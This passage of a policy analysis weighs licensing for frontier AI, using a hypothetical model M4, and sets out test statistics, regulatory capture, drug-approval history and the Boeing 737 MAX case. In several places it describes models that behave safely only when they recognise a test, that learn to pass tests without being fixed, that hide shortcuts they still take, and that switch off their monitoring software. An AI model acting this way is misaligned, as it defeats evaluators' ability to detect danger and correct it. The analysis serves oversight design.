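| Regulator at 5%, two independent tests | 0.32% | 19% |
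| Regulator at 5%, two tests with identical errors | 0.8% | 10% |
| Regulator below 0.9%, one test | 0% | 100% |

Real tests probably fall between independent and identical. Suppose a fifth of dangerous models detect every test and behave safely during it, while any single test catches 75% of the others. One test still catches 60% of all dangerous models, as before. But two tests now leave dangerous releases at 0.5%, and further tests can't reduce them below 0.4%. If the false alarms are independent, ten tests would also block 65% of the safe models.

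Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the test results depend on that strategy, and combining them adds limited information. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI system. In a well-designed evaluation, the system can't distinguish testing from deployment.

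An agency choosing a second test for M4 should therefore look for one that would fail for different reasons than the first. If the first test consisted of simulated projects, an examination of M4's internals or training records would probably add more than another batch of projects. The second test also has to separate dangerous models from safe ones. A test that flags 90% of dangerous models is worthless if it also flags 90% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that if a procedure draws out harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one clean run is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary benchmark. On that benchmark, a dangerous model produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often.

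### When the developer is too confident

A developer can make the same mistake without being reckless. Suppose Marlow has the same 5% threshold as the regulator but believes only 0.5% of models like its own are dangerous. After a flag, Marlow would put the probability that M4 is dangerous at 2.9% and release it. A regulator that correctly believes the share is 2% would put that probability at 10.9% and refuse approval.

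If all developers were this confident, the regulator would again remove 1.2 points of dangerous releases. This still counts as knowingly accepted risk, because Marlow saw the flag, even though its executives may sincerely believe they are being careful. Stricter penalties might not change their minds, because people who are sure nothing will go wrong don't expect to pay them.

Leaving the decision to many developers also makes it likely that the most optimistic one will go ahead. If ten companies have similarly dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly dismissing the warning signs, there is a 65% chance that at least one will release its model. A single agency no wiser than the companies would make that mistake only 10% of the time, but when it did, all ten models could go into use.

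The correction works only if the regulator's beliefs are more accurate than the developer's. A regulator that shared Marlow's estimate of 0.5% would approve everything. One that thought 11% of models were dangerous would estimate a 5.2% chance of danger even for a clean model, and would refuse everything. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the possibility that a regulator could dramatically overestimate the probability or severity of a catastrophe. An agency that has reviewed several companies' models has some basis for its estimate, but nobody has a long record of frontier models known to be either safe or dangerous.

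### How companies respond to the standard

So far the example has fixed which tests developers run, but a real company would choose its tests with the approval decision in mind. In the example, an untested model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, which is already below the regulator's 5% threshold. If the regulator could only approve or reject what a company submitted, companies could skip the test and still get approval, and the rate of dangerous releases would stay at 2%. The regulator's stricter threshold has an effect only if the law also lets the regulator require testing.

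In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a company pays for research on its product and gains the same amount from approval whether the product turns out good or bad. The research results are public and truthful. The company continues the research until the evidence is good enough for approval or so discouraging that more research isn't worth the cost.

If the company can apply only once and the agency must give a final answer, the company stops its research as soon as approval is barely worthwhile for the agency. On average, the agency then gains nothing from the research. An agency that can keep asking for more evidence, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, sets a higher standard, because it benefits from the extra research without paying for it.

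The higher standard leads companies to give up earlier on products with poor early results, including some good ones. Henry and Ottaviani find that the agency approves the fewest bad products when it can always ask for more evidence, but that companies are then most likely to abandon good products. Both the agency and the company do better if the agency commits to a somewhat lower standard before the research starts, because the company then has more reason to continue. This supports settling M4's certification basis in advance, as *Certified Safe* recommends.

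Their results also include an argument against a strong regulator. If research is expensive enough, society does better when the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, partly because a strict agency ignores the company's profits and research costs. This reason is weaker when a disaster would cost the public far more than the company could earn.

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, assume that a company starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does. The company can run up to two experiments, in public and at its own expense, before it applies for approval or gives up. Both sides prefer good products, but the regulator has a higher standard. They note that a regulator with a lower standard than the company's would not need to impose any hurdles.

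In their model, approval deters companies from submitting the worst products, which would probably fail the experiments. But it can't screen out products just below the standard, because some do well in an experiment and look like better ones. The agency therefore approves some products below the standard and rejects some that meet it. It would make neither mistake if it knew what the company knew and could run its own experiments. For M4, this is a reason to give the agency Marlow's internal records as well as its test results.

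Carpenter and Ting also show that the cost of an experiment can make a company's decision to run it informative. A company that pays for a second trial after a failure may have good reason to believe in its product. Marlow could run 3,000 simulated projects for $3 million, so running them would reveal little about its private view of M4.

They tested their predictions on FDA-approved drugs, treating serious label changes or withdrawals in other rich countries as signs of a bad approval. Among larger companies' drugs with long development times, more experienced companies had fewer bad approvals, as predicted. They also predicted that larger companies would have more bad approvals among drugs developed quickly, but the evidence for this was mixed. This second prediction is more relevant to AI because frontier developers are mostly large and fast. The measures are also rough, since a label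 change may reflect something nobody could have known at the time of approval.

### Hiding results and training for the test

Both analyses assume that companies cannot hide or falsify their results. An approval rule gives companies a stronger reason to try, because a bad result could block the product's release.

A company could do this without falsifying any result. Suppose developers may run the test in the example three times and submit only the best result, and that errors are independent between runs. A dangerous model then gets at least one clean result 78% of the time, and dangerous releases rise from 0.8% to 1.57% of all models. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment on a similar problem, in which participants playing researchers could manipulate the choice of sample to win approval. They did this largely as theory predicted, and they benefited from it. The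 participants playing evaluators departed significantly from the predicted behavior.

Henry and Ottaviani's results still hold if only the company sees the evidence, provided that it can prove what it found and the agency knows how long the research lasted. An agency that knew Marlow had run three tests could assume that the two missing results were flags. The probability of danger would then be about 25%, and the agency would refuse M4. The law should therefore require developers to register each test before they run it. Henry and Ottaviani (2014) also considered strategic withholding of information in an earlier draft of *Research and the Approval Process*, but in the published version they leave false reporting to later work.

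Registration can't reveal a test that Marlow chose not to run. If every bad result might lead to a refusal, Marlow's managers may prefer that nobody look for problems outside the required list. An agency could reduce this temptation by running its own unannounced tests and by treating problems that Marlow reports voluntarily more leniently than problems the agency finds.

A refusal is also seldom final. Under the release rules in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), regulators could respond to inadequate test results by asking for more tests, more safeguards or further training. In the example, suppose developers retrain all 1,100 flagged models until they pass. If retraining fixes half of the 120 dangerous ones and teaches the other half only to pass the test, dangerous releases rise from 0.8% to 1.4%. If it fixes none, they return to 2%, and the regulator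 will only have delayed them. This concern is realistic, because in the small training run that Google described in October 2026, a misapplied penalty led a model to mention its shortcuts less often while still taking them. The agency would need to keep some tests secret and use those on the retrained models.

### Whether approval makes developers more careful

The example also assumes that 2% of models are dangerous with or without a license requirement. A license could lower that share, because a company that might lose $3 billion in revenue has a reason to fix problems before it applies. If this halved the share to 1%, only 0.4% of models would be dangerous and still be released under the 5% regulator.

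Approval could also make developers less careful, if they relied on the regulator to catch dangerous models. The share of models that are dangerous would have to rise from 2% to 5%, which would take a large drop in care, before there were as many dangerous releases as there were without the regulator's one test. If the test caught only 30% of dangerous models, a rise to 2.9% would be enough.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) argues that weak safety rules can backfire. It models a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety for the company that makes a general-purpose AI system, for a specialist company that adapts it, or for both. For example, each company might spend less on safety because it expects the other to do the work. Similarly, if the agency approved M4, Marlow's customers might stop checking it for themselves.

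A developer also decides how risky a project to start. Guerreiro and colleagues find that developers still create algorithms that are too risky even when release requires approval. In their model, mandatory testing combined with liability for harm comes close to the best outcome for society without requiring approval, even if the developer can't pay for all the damage. But this result assumes that a small trial completely reveals the harm an algorithm will do. If M4 behaved well in the trial because it recognized that it was being tested, Marlow would release it in good faith and face liability only after the damage.

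### The routes and what happens to each

Even a strict regulator can act only on the evidence it has, and Carpenter and Ezell sketch several ways that evidence can be incomplete. The regulator may never see a developer or its models, may see only some of the tests, or may review a model that somebody later modifies. It may also see every test, but the tests may still miss the danger.

| Route to a dangerous deployment | Effect of a license | What the effect depends on |
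|---|---|---|
| The developer sees evidence of danger and accepts the risk | Closes the route | The evidence reaches a regulator with a lower threshold |
| The developer sees a warning and wrongly dismisses it | Closes much of the route | The regulator judges the danger more accurately |
| Nobody runs the test that would reveal the danger | Narrows the route | The law requires that test, or the regulator runs it |
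| The model passes every test because it behaves differently in use | Leaves the route mostly open | New kinds of evidence that do not share the same errors |
| The developer hides bad results or avoids looking for them | May widen the route | Registered tests, access to records and unannounced checks |
| The developer trains the model to pass without fixing it | May widen the route | Secret tests for the retrained model |
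| The developer takes less care because it relies on the regulator | May widen the route | Good tests and a real cost to the developer when a model fails |
| The regulator sees evidence of danger and approves anyway | Moves the decision without closing the route | The regulator's threshold stays below the developer's |
| Somebody changes the model after approval | Narrows the route | New tests for changed models, and limits on tools and running time |
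| The developer uses the model internally, or a thief copies it, before release | Leaves the route open if the law covers only release | Permission and security requirements that start before or during training |
| A developer outside the regime releases the model | Leaves the route open | Wider coverage or agreements with other countries |

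## Costs of delay and effects on competition

Most models submitted for approval will probably be safe. A strict regulator refuses some of these by mistake, about one in ten in the last section's example, and the rest reach users later than they would without licensing. Opponents of licensing argue that these losses outweigh the harm it prevents.

### The argument that caution costs lives

In 2023, the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* that many required audits would be out of date before anyone finished them, because developers update AI systems weekly or even daily. In a 2026 essay, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, they contrasted AI models, which last 10 to 15 months, with drugs, which typically take 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration. Castro (2026), in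 *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, cited the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years.

Those figures overstate the delay a review would add, because companies spend much of that time developing the product. The FDA takes about a year to review a finished application for a new drug, but even a year's delay would use up most of a frontier model's commercial life.

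Thierer and Chilson's main medical example is propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it went on sale in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. Thierer and Chilson cite estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls such deaths an "invisible graveyard". Nobody can identify the patients who died because of the delays, so officials rarely take the blame.

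Some evidence suggests that blame works this way. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner said that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a new drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count. Seidman (1977) quotes him in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* and recounts a story from several FDA staff about an official who could block heart drugs. The official distrusted the companies and thought doctors already had enough drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972.

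A similar bias in an AI agency could be expensive. In the last section's example, society gains $10 billion from a safe model and loses $190 billion from a dangerous one, so an agency acting for society would accept up to a 5% chance of danger. If officials take the blame for the whole loss but get credit for only a tenth of the benefit, they will accept only a 1/191 chance, or about 0.5%. They will then refuse every model, because even one that passes the test has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. Compared with releasing every model, the 5% agency leaves society better off by an average of $1.3 billion per model, while the blame-averse agency leaves it worse off by $6 billion.

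### What the 1962 drug law cost

The best-known attempt to measure such losses is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which made companies prove that new drugs worked. Peltzman used growth in the demand for drugs to estimate how many drugs with new active ingredients companies would have introduced without the law. He estimated 41 a year, compared with the actual 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021). The number of new drugs in the United States also fell by 54% relative to Britain.

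To test whether the missing drugs were useless, Peltzman compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand should have fallen as doctors gained experience with the drugs. He found little difference, even for drugs from before 1962. He concluded that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was similar to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

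The FDA disputed this at Senate hearings in 1973. It said the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's method already allowed for that. Its better objection was that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly stable for 22 years, so the law had mostly eliminated minor ones. Peltzman replied that "important" was a subjective label and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a statistically significant shift. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who led the hearings, attacked using sales to measure value, because doctors often prescribe badly. His objection is hard to dismiss, since Peltzman's estimate of the law's benefit depends on doctors learning which drugs work.

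Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. The pharmacologist William Wardell had a list of such drugs. He compared the drugs introduced in the two countries from 1962 to 1971 and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. In 1974 a senior FDA official retracted the agency's earlier denials of a lag. One of the drugs unavailable to Americans was practolol, a heart drug with fewer side effects on the lungs than propranolol. Its British manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes.

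Peltzman's main estimate is also less relevant to misalignment than its fame suggests. The United States had required evidence of drug safety since 1938, and he measured the cost of the later requirement to prove effectiveness. An AI license aimed at misalignment would not require Marlow to show that M4 is useful. Peltzman also tried to weigh thalidomide-like disasters against delays to major medical advances, but that part of his work was highly speculative.

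Some of the delay in drug approval came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review-time targets. Mulligan cites a 2008 study which found that the reforms brought large benefits to consumers with minimal loss of safety. An AI agency with enough reviewers could similarly decide applications faster without lowering its standards.

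### How strict a test should be

The FDA may be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the best standard for each of 25 deadly diseases. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. They found that a chance of 23.9% to 27.8% would be better for pancreatic cancer, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

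An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. A trial can approve a useless drug, which exposes patients to side effects, or reject a good one, which leaves them with the disease. The calculation puts both harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Side effects score 0.07 for every drug. The score for a disease is:

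severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

The method then finds the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total expected harm, including harm to patients who take a useless drug in the trial or wait for a good one while it runs. These are some of the 2015 results:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
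| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Coronary (ischemic) heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

FEE welcomed the 2015 paper in an article arguing that the FDA is far too conservative. The paper supports that claim for 20 of the 25 diseases, but it found the usual standard too lenient for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. Its calculation assumes that half of all drugs in trials work, whatever the standard. If an easier standard led companies to test weaker drugs, the best standard would be stricter than the paper's figures.

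The same reasoning supports different standards for different uses of an AI model, even though a model, unlike a drug, may do much of its harm to people who don't use it. An agency could require less evidence before allowing a model to be used for urgent medical research on isolated computers, where the benefit is larger and the possible damage smaller.

### What happens during a review

Delay may cost more in AI than in medicine because the technology changes so quickly. METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, on tasks that mostly involve software. During a review of *d* days, it therefore grows by a factor of:

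2^(d/110)

Suppose M4 can handle 20-hour tasks, as well as any model in the world, on the day Marlow applies.

| Length of review | Growth in task length | What the newest models can handle by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 24 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold | 35 hours |
| 180 days, the legal limit for a drug application | 3.1-fold | 62 hours |
| One year, about the length of a standard drug review | 10-fold | 200 hours |

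The first two rows correspond to the US government's review window, which went from 90 days to 30.

The table probably overstates what most users would lose. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A 90-day delay would therefore matter more to a programmer than to someone choosing a research direction. But progress could accelerate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent this. If the doubling time halved, the length of tasks models can complete would grow 3.1-fold during a 90-day review.

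If every model must wait 90 days for approval, users get each improvement 90 days later, but their models improve as quickly as before. Progress slows only if developers need the revenue from one model to build the next, or if the law also restricts the use of new models in research.

Competitors that face the same review lose the same time, so Marlow's position among them hardly changes. A developer outside the regime could release a model equal to M4 on the day Marlow applies, and have a much better one on sale by the time M4's 90-day review ends. The review would also shorten closed models' lead over open-weight ones by three months. Castro compares this to the debate over encryption, where restricting mainstream American companies would do little to stop determined criminals from getting the technology elsewhere.

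The delay could do the most damage to people who defend computer networks. If M4 is good at finding security flaws and attackers already have a similar model, defenders will have weaker tools for as long as the review lasts. Thierer and Chilson think giving defenders early access is reasonable, and an agency could do this with a limited approval. But limited approval works better for a model whose main danger is misuse. A bank that used M4 to guard its network would have to give it access to sensitive systems, and M4 sometimes switches off the software that monitors it.

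### Fixed costs and new competitors

Drug companies' paperwork grew far longer after 1962. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958, and about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes for an anesthetic in 1968. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that regulation was a major cause of the higher cost and risk of developing drugs, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

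Large companies have an advantage because the cost of an application does not depend much on the applicant's size. Suppose approval of a frontier model costs $20 million in tests, staff and lawyers. That is 3% of the $700 million that Marlow earns from AI in a year, but 22% of the $90 million that its smaller competitor earns. Marlow can also survive several months without income from M4, while a start-up with one product may run out of money.

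Barriers like these can raise prices for customers, as they have for generic drugs. Mulligan cites FDA figures for drugs whose patents have expired. The generic version sold for 6% less than the original when one generic manufacturer was approved, 48% less with two, and 56% less with three. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on generic drug applications but included no way to enforce the deadline. In 2015 the median approval took 42 months, and at least a quarter of markets had only one approved generic manufacturer. After Congress and a new commissioner made competition a priority in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73.

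Supporters of licensing reply that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and those that can could also afford an application. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt Marlow's competitor, along with the start-ups and university laboratories that Thierer and Chilson worry about. This is a good answer as long as training costs far more than approval, but it gets weaker as training gets cheaper. Magic spent about $4 million on pretraining a competitive model, a fifth of the assumed cost of approval. A company that outgrows the exemption would also face a sudden cost, which might lead a promising start-up to stay small or sell itself to a licensed rival.

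Higher barriers might have one safety benefit. With fewer developers, there is less chance that an unusually optimistic one will release a dangerous model. But the barriers would also harm the public by weakening competition, and a law could reduce the same risk more directly by requiring better tests.

Rules that are hard to find out can also favor large companies. Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (September 2026) that big companies had read the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing models, while most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish it. In October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models the framework covered. A small developer can't prepare for a review if it hasn't seen the standards, so publishing them would help new companies, and it would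 barely reduce safety if the agency kept the test questions secret.

### Reviewing during development

A 90-day review can delay a release by less than 90 days if the agency starts before the model is ready. OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 after training it, and an agency could have done much of its work in that time. Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein, quoted by the AI Now Institute, see a lesson for AI in the FDA's involvement from before a product's design until after its sale. If the agency agreed on M4's requirements during training and read the results as they arrived, it might need only another 30 days at the end. Tasks would then grow 1.2-fold during the wait instead of 1.8-fold.

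Some of the review can't start early because late training can change how a model behaves, so the agency has to run its most important tests on the finished version. Reviewing during development also requires the agency to assign staff to models that may never reach the market.

### When waiting is worth it

A delay can have benefits of its own if people learn about a danger in the meantime and could not undo the harm later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model of this situation. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should adopt the technology once:

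gain from using it this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the paper's illustration, these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. A sector should therefore wait to adopt the technology until the yearly gain from using it exceeds 0.5% of what the sector would lose if it were stuck with it after a disaster.

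Even a share this small leads to very slow adoption, because the lasting loss is huge. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Private companies adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage.

It seems odd that a better technology should spread more slowly, but two of the model's assumptions explain it: the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, and future gains and losses are discounted at 4% a year. With growth of 3.8%, damage in the distant future counts for almost as much as damage today. For a sector where the damage is three times output, the lasting loss at the start equals about 190 years of current output at 2.6% growth, but 1,050 years at 3.8%. The model does not apply to growth above 4%.

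The result also requires the damage to be larger than the technology's benefits. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth makes faster adoption better. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn about AI mainly by using it, as Altman told the Senate in 2023, some early adoption would be useful as an experiment. The model has a single economy with one planner. If a foreign developer releases a similar system anyway, waiting at home avoids less of the damage.

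The model doesn't justify a short review on its own either. If no disaster happened for 90 days, the probability that the technology is disastrous would fall only from 20% to 19.8%. A clean result on the test in the last section's example would lower it from 20% to 10%, which would take about 16 years by waiting alone. A 90-day delay is worthwhile if the agency and Marlow spend it running tests that could reveal a problem, but close to worthless if the application sits in a queue.

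The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than regulation in advance in many scenarios. His argument is weaker for disasters that cause more damage than the developer could pay for.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a compromise called a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the potential damage is low may adopt the new technology whenever they like, while the others have to wait until a set date. In their model, some version of this rule is always better than no regulation, provided that companies bear less than the full damage. For M4, the agency could approve short writing and coding jobs within days and bar its use on power grids and week-long unattended projects until the longer tests are done. Marlow would earn income from M4 during the review, and most of its customers would hardly notice the delay.

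## Industry influence over the regulator

A sandbox, like any other form of approval, helps only if the agency running it stays stricter than the companies it supervises. In the example of 10,000 models, raising the regulator's approval threshold from 5% to 15% eliminated the benefit of requiring approval. Marlow might bring about such a change without bribing anyone, by supplying most of the agency's information, hiring its best reviewers and running many of its tests.

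### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry with political power usually prefers rules that keep out new competitors to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would share the cash. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating US airlines had not allowed a new trunk line to start since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

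A license to train or release AI models also controls entry to the market, so Stigler's theory often comes up in debates about licensing. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article.

Stigler told researchers to deduce the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider that far too easy, since almost any rule leaves somebody better off. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To establish it, a critic should:

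- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift

A motive alone does not meet this standard. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to repeal federal railroad regulation, because the regulators would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter proves only that Olney predicted this.

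They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gains from the regulation, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new law and agency. If lobbying raised an AI agency's threshold for rejecting models so high that it approved all of them, the capture would be strong, because the public would fund reviews and put up with delays that prevented no harm.

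Stigler worried about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades has been what they call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. An AI agency could have both problems if it demanded expensive paperwork from newcomers and asked the largest developers few hard questions.

### Influence without bribery

Officials who know they lack expertise seek it from others, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the dominant AI companies that supply it have interests of their own. The paper treats this as a reason for lawmakers to be wary of regulating in haste. Marlow's engineers might, in good faith, recommend hour-long tests because those are the tests they know how to run. If the agency adopted them, it would miss M4's behavior on week-long projects.

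The prospect of an industry job can have a similar effect. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. This can happen without a deal, because an examiner who hopes for a job has a reason to please many possible employers. Officials who spend years among an industry's engineers may also come to share their assumptions without noticing. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture only when companies deliberately caused it and it harmed the public.

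*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and expects that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, will also try to influence a central regulator. These professions might want M4 kept off the market for reasons unrelated to its safety.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

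The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX is the best-documented recent case of an approval agency failing while it depended on the applicant. Most of what follows comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Boeing developed the MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed,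 MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

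In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing said no rule required it to share the documents with the FAA.

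In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

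The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were known as authorized representatives. One of them agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. At least four knew about the 10-second simulator result and did not report it to the FAA. In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but colleagues dismissed the concerns and the FAA never learned of them. Not all of this broke FAA rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

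The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a failure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That winter, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

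The committee's staff blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight" that they attributed to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. A panel appointed by the Transportation Department had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and penalized managers who interfere with those employees. The next month, in a settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

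### Capture or ignorance?

Asking what FAA officials would have decided if they had read Boeing's files helps separate capture from ignorance. The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual had outdated information and might well have refused if they had known about the redesign. Their decision looks more like ignorance than capture, and Boeing was largely responsible for that ignorance.

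Other decisions are harder to explain that way. FAA specialists objected to the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787, but their managers overruled them and sided with the company. The FAA also let Boeing build the MAX without a crew alerting system that had been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982, after Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. Officials knew what they were accepting in both cases, so capture is a plausible explanation, although a regulator may legitimately decide that a safety feature costs too much. The decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash is also ambiguous, because the FAA knew the risk but may have believed that the reminder to pilots would be enough.

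The remedy depends on whether the agency knew about M4's 4 failures in 200 projects. If Marlow's staff ran the agency's tests and did not report the failures, the agency would need Marlow's records and testers of its own. More records would not help if the agency's managers had read about the failures and approved M4 to please Marlow.

### Drug review fees

Drug companies' review fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not reward approval. But Congress has to renew the fee system every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review times, with the industry.

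The best evidence of harm concerns the review deadlines. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with similar drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed the data. The study that Mulligan cites found minimal loss of safety overall. Both findings could be right if faster reviews were mostly sound but reviewers rushed some decisions near the deadline.

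Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, rushed decisions would count as capture only if companies had sought the deadlines in order to weaken reviews. Reviewers would face the same deadline pressure if taxpayers paid for the reviews in full. For AI, this is an argument for letting the agency pause the deadline when a test reveals something new.

Dependence on fees could be a bigger problem for an AI agency than for the FDA, because it would have far fewer applicants. If ten developers split the cost of a $100 million agency equally, the agency would lose a tenth of its budget if one left. Congress could reduce the developers' leverage by setting total fees by law and dividing them among the remaining companies whenever one left.

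### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines these channels in AI, drawing on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The table lists the channels that interviewees most often called important, with invented examples of how each might affect the review of M4.

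| Channel | Interviews | How it might affect M4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Marlow persuades the agency that hour-long tasks are the proper test |
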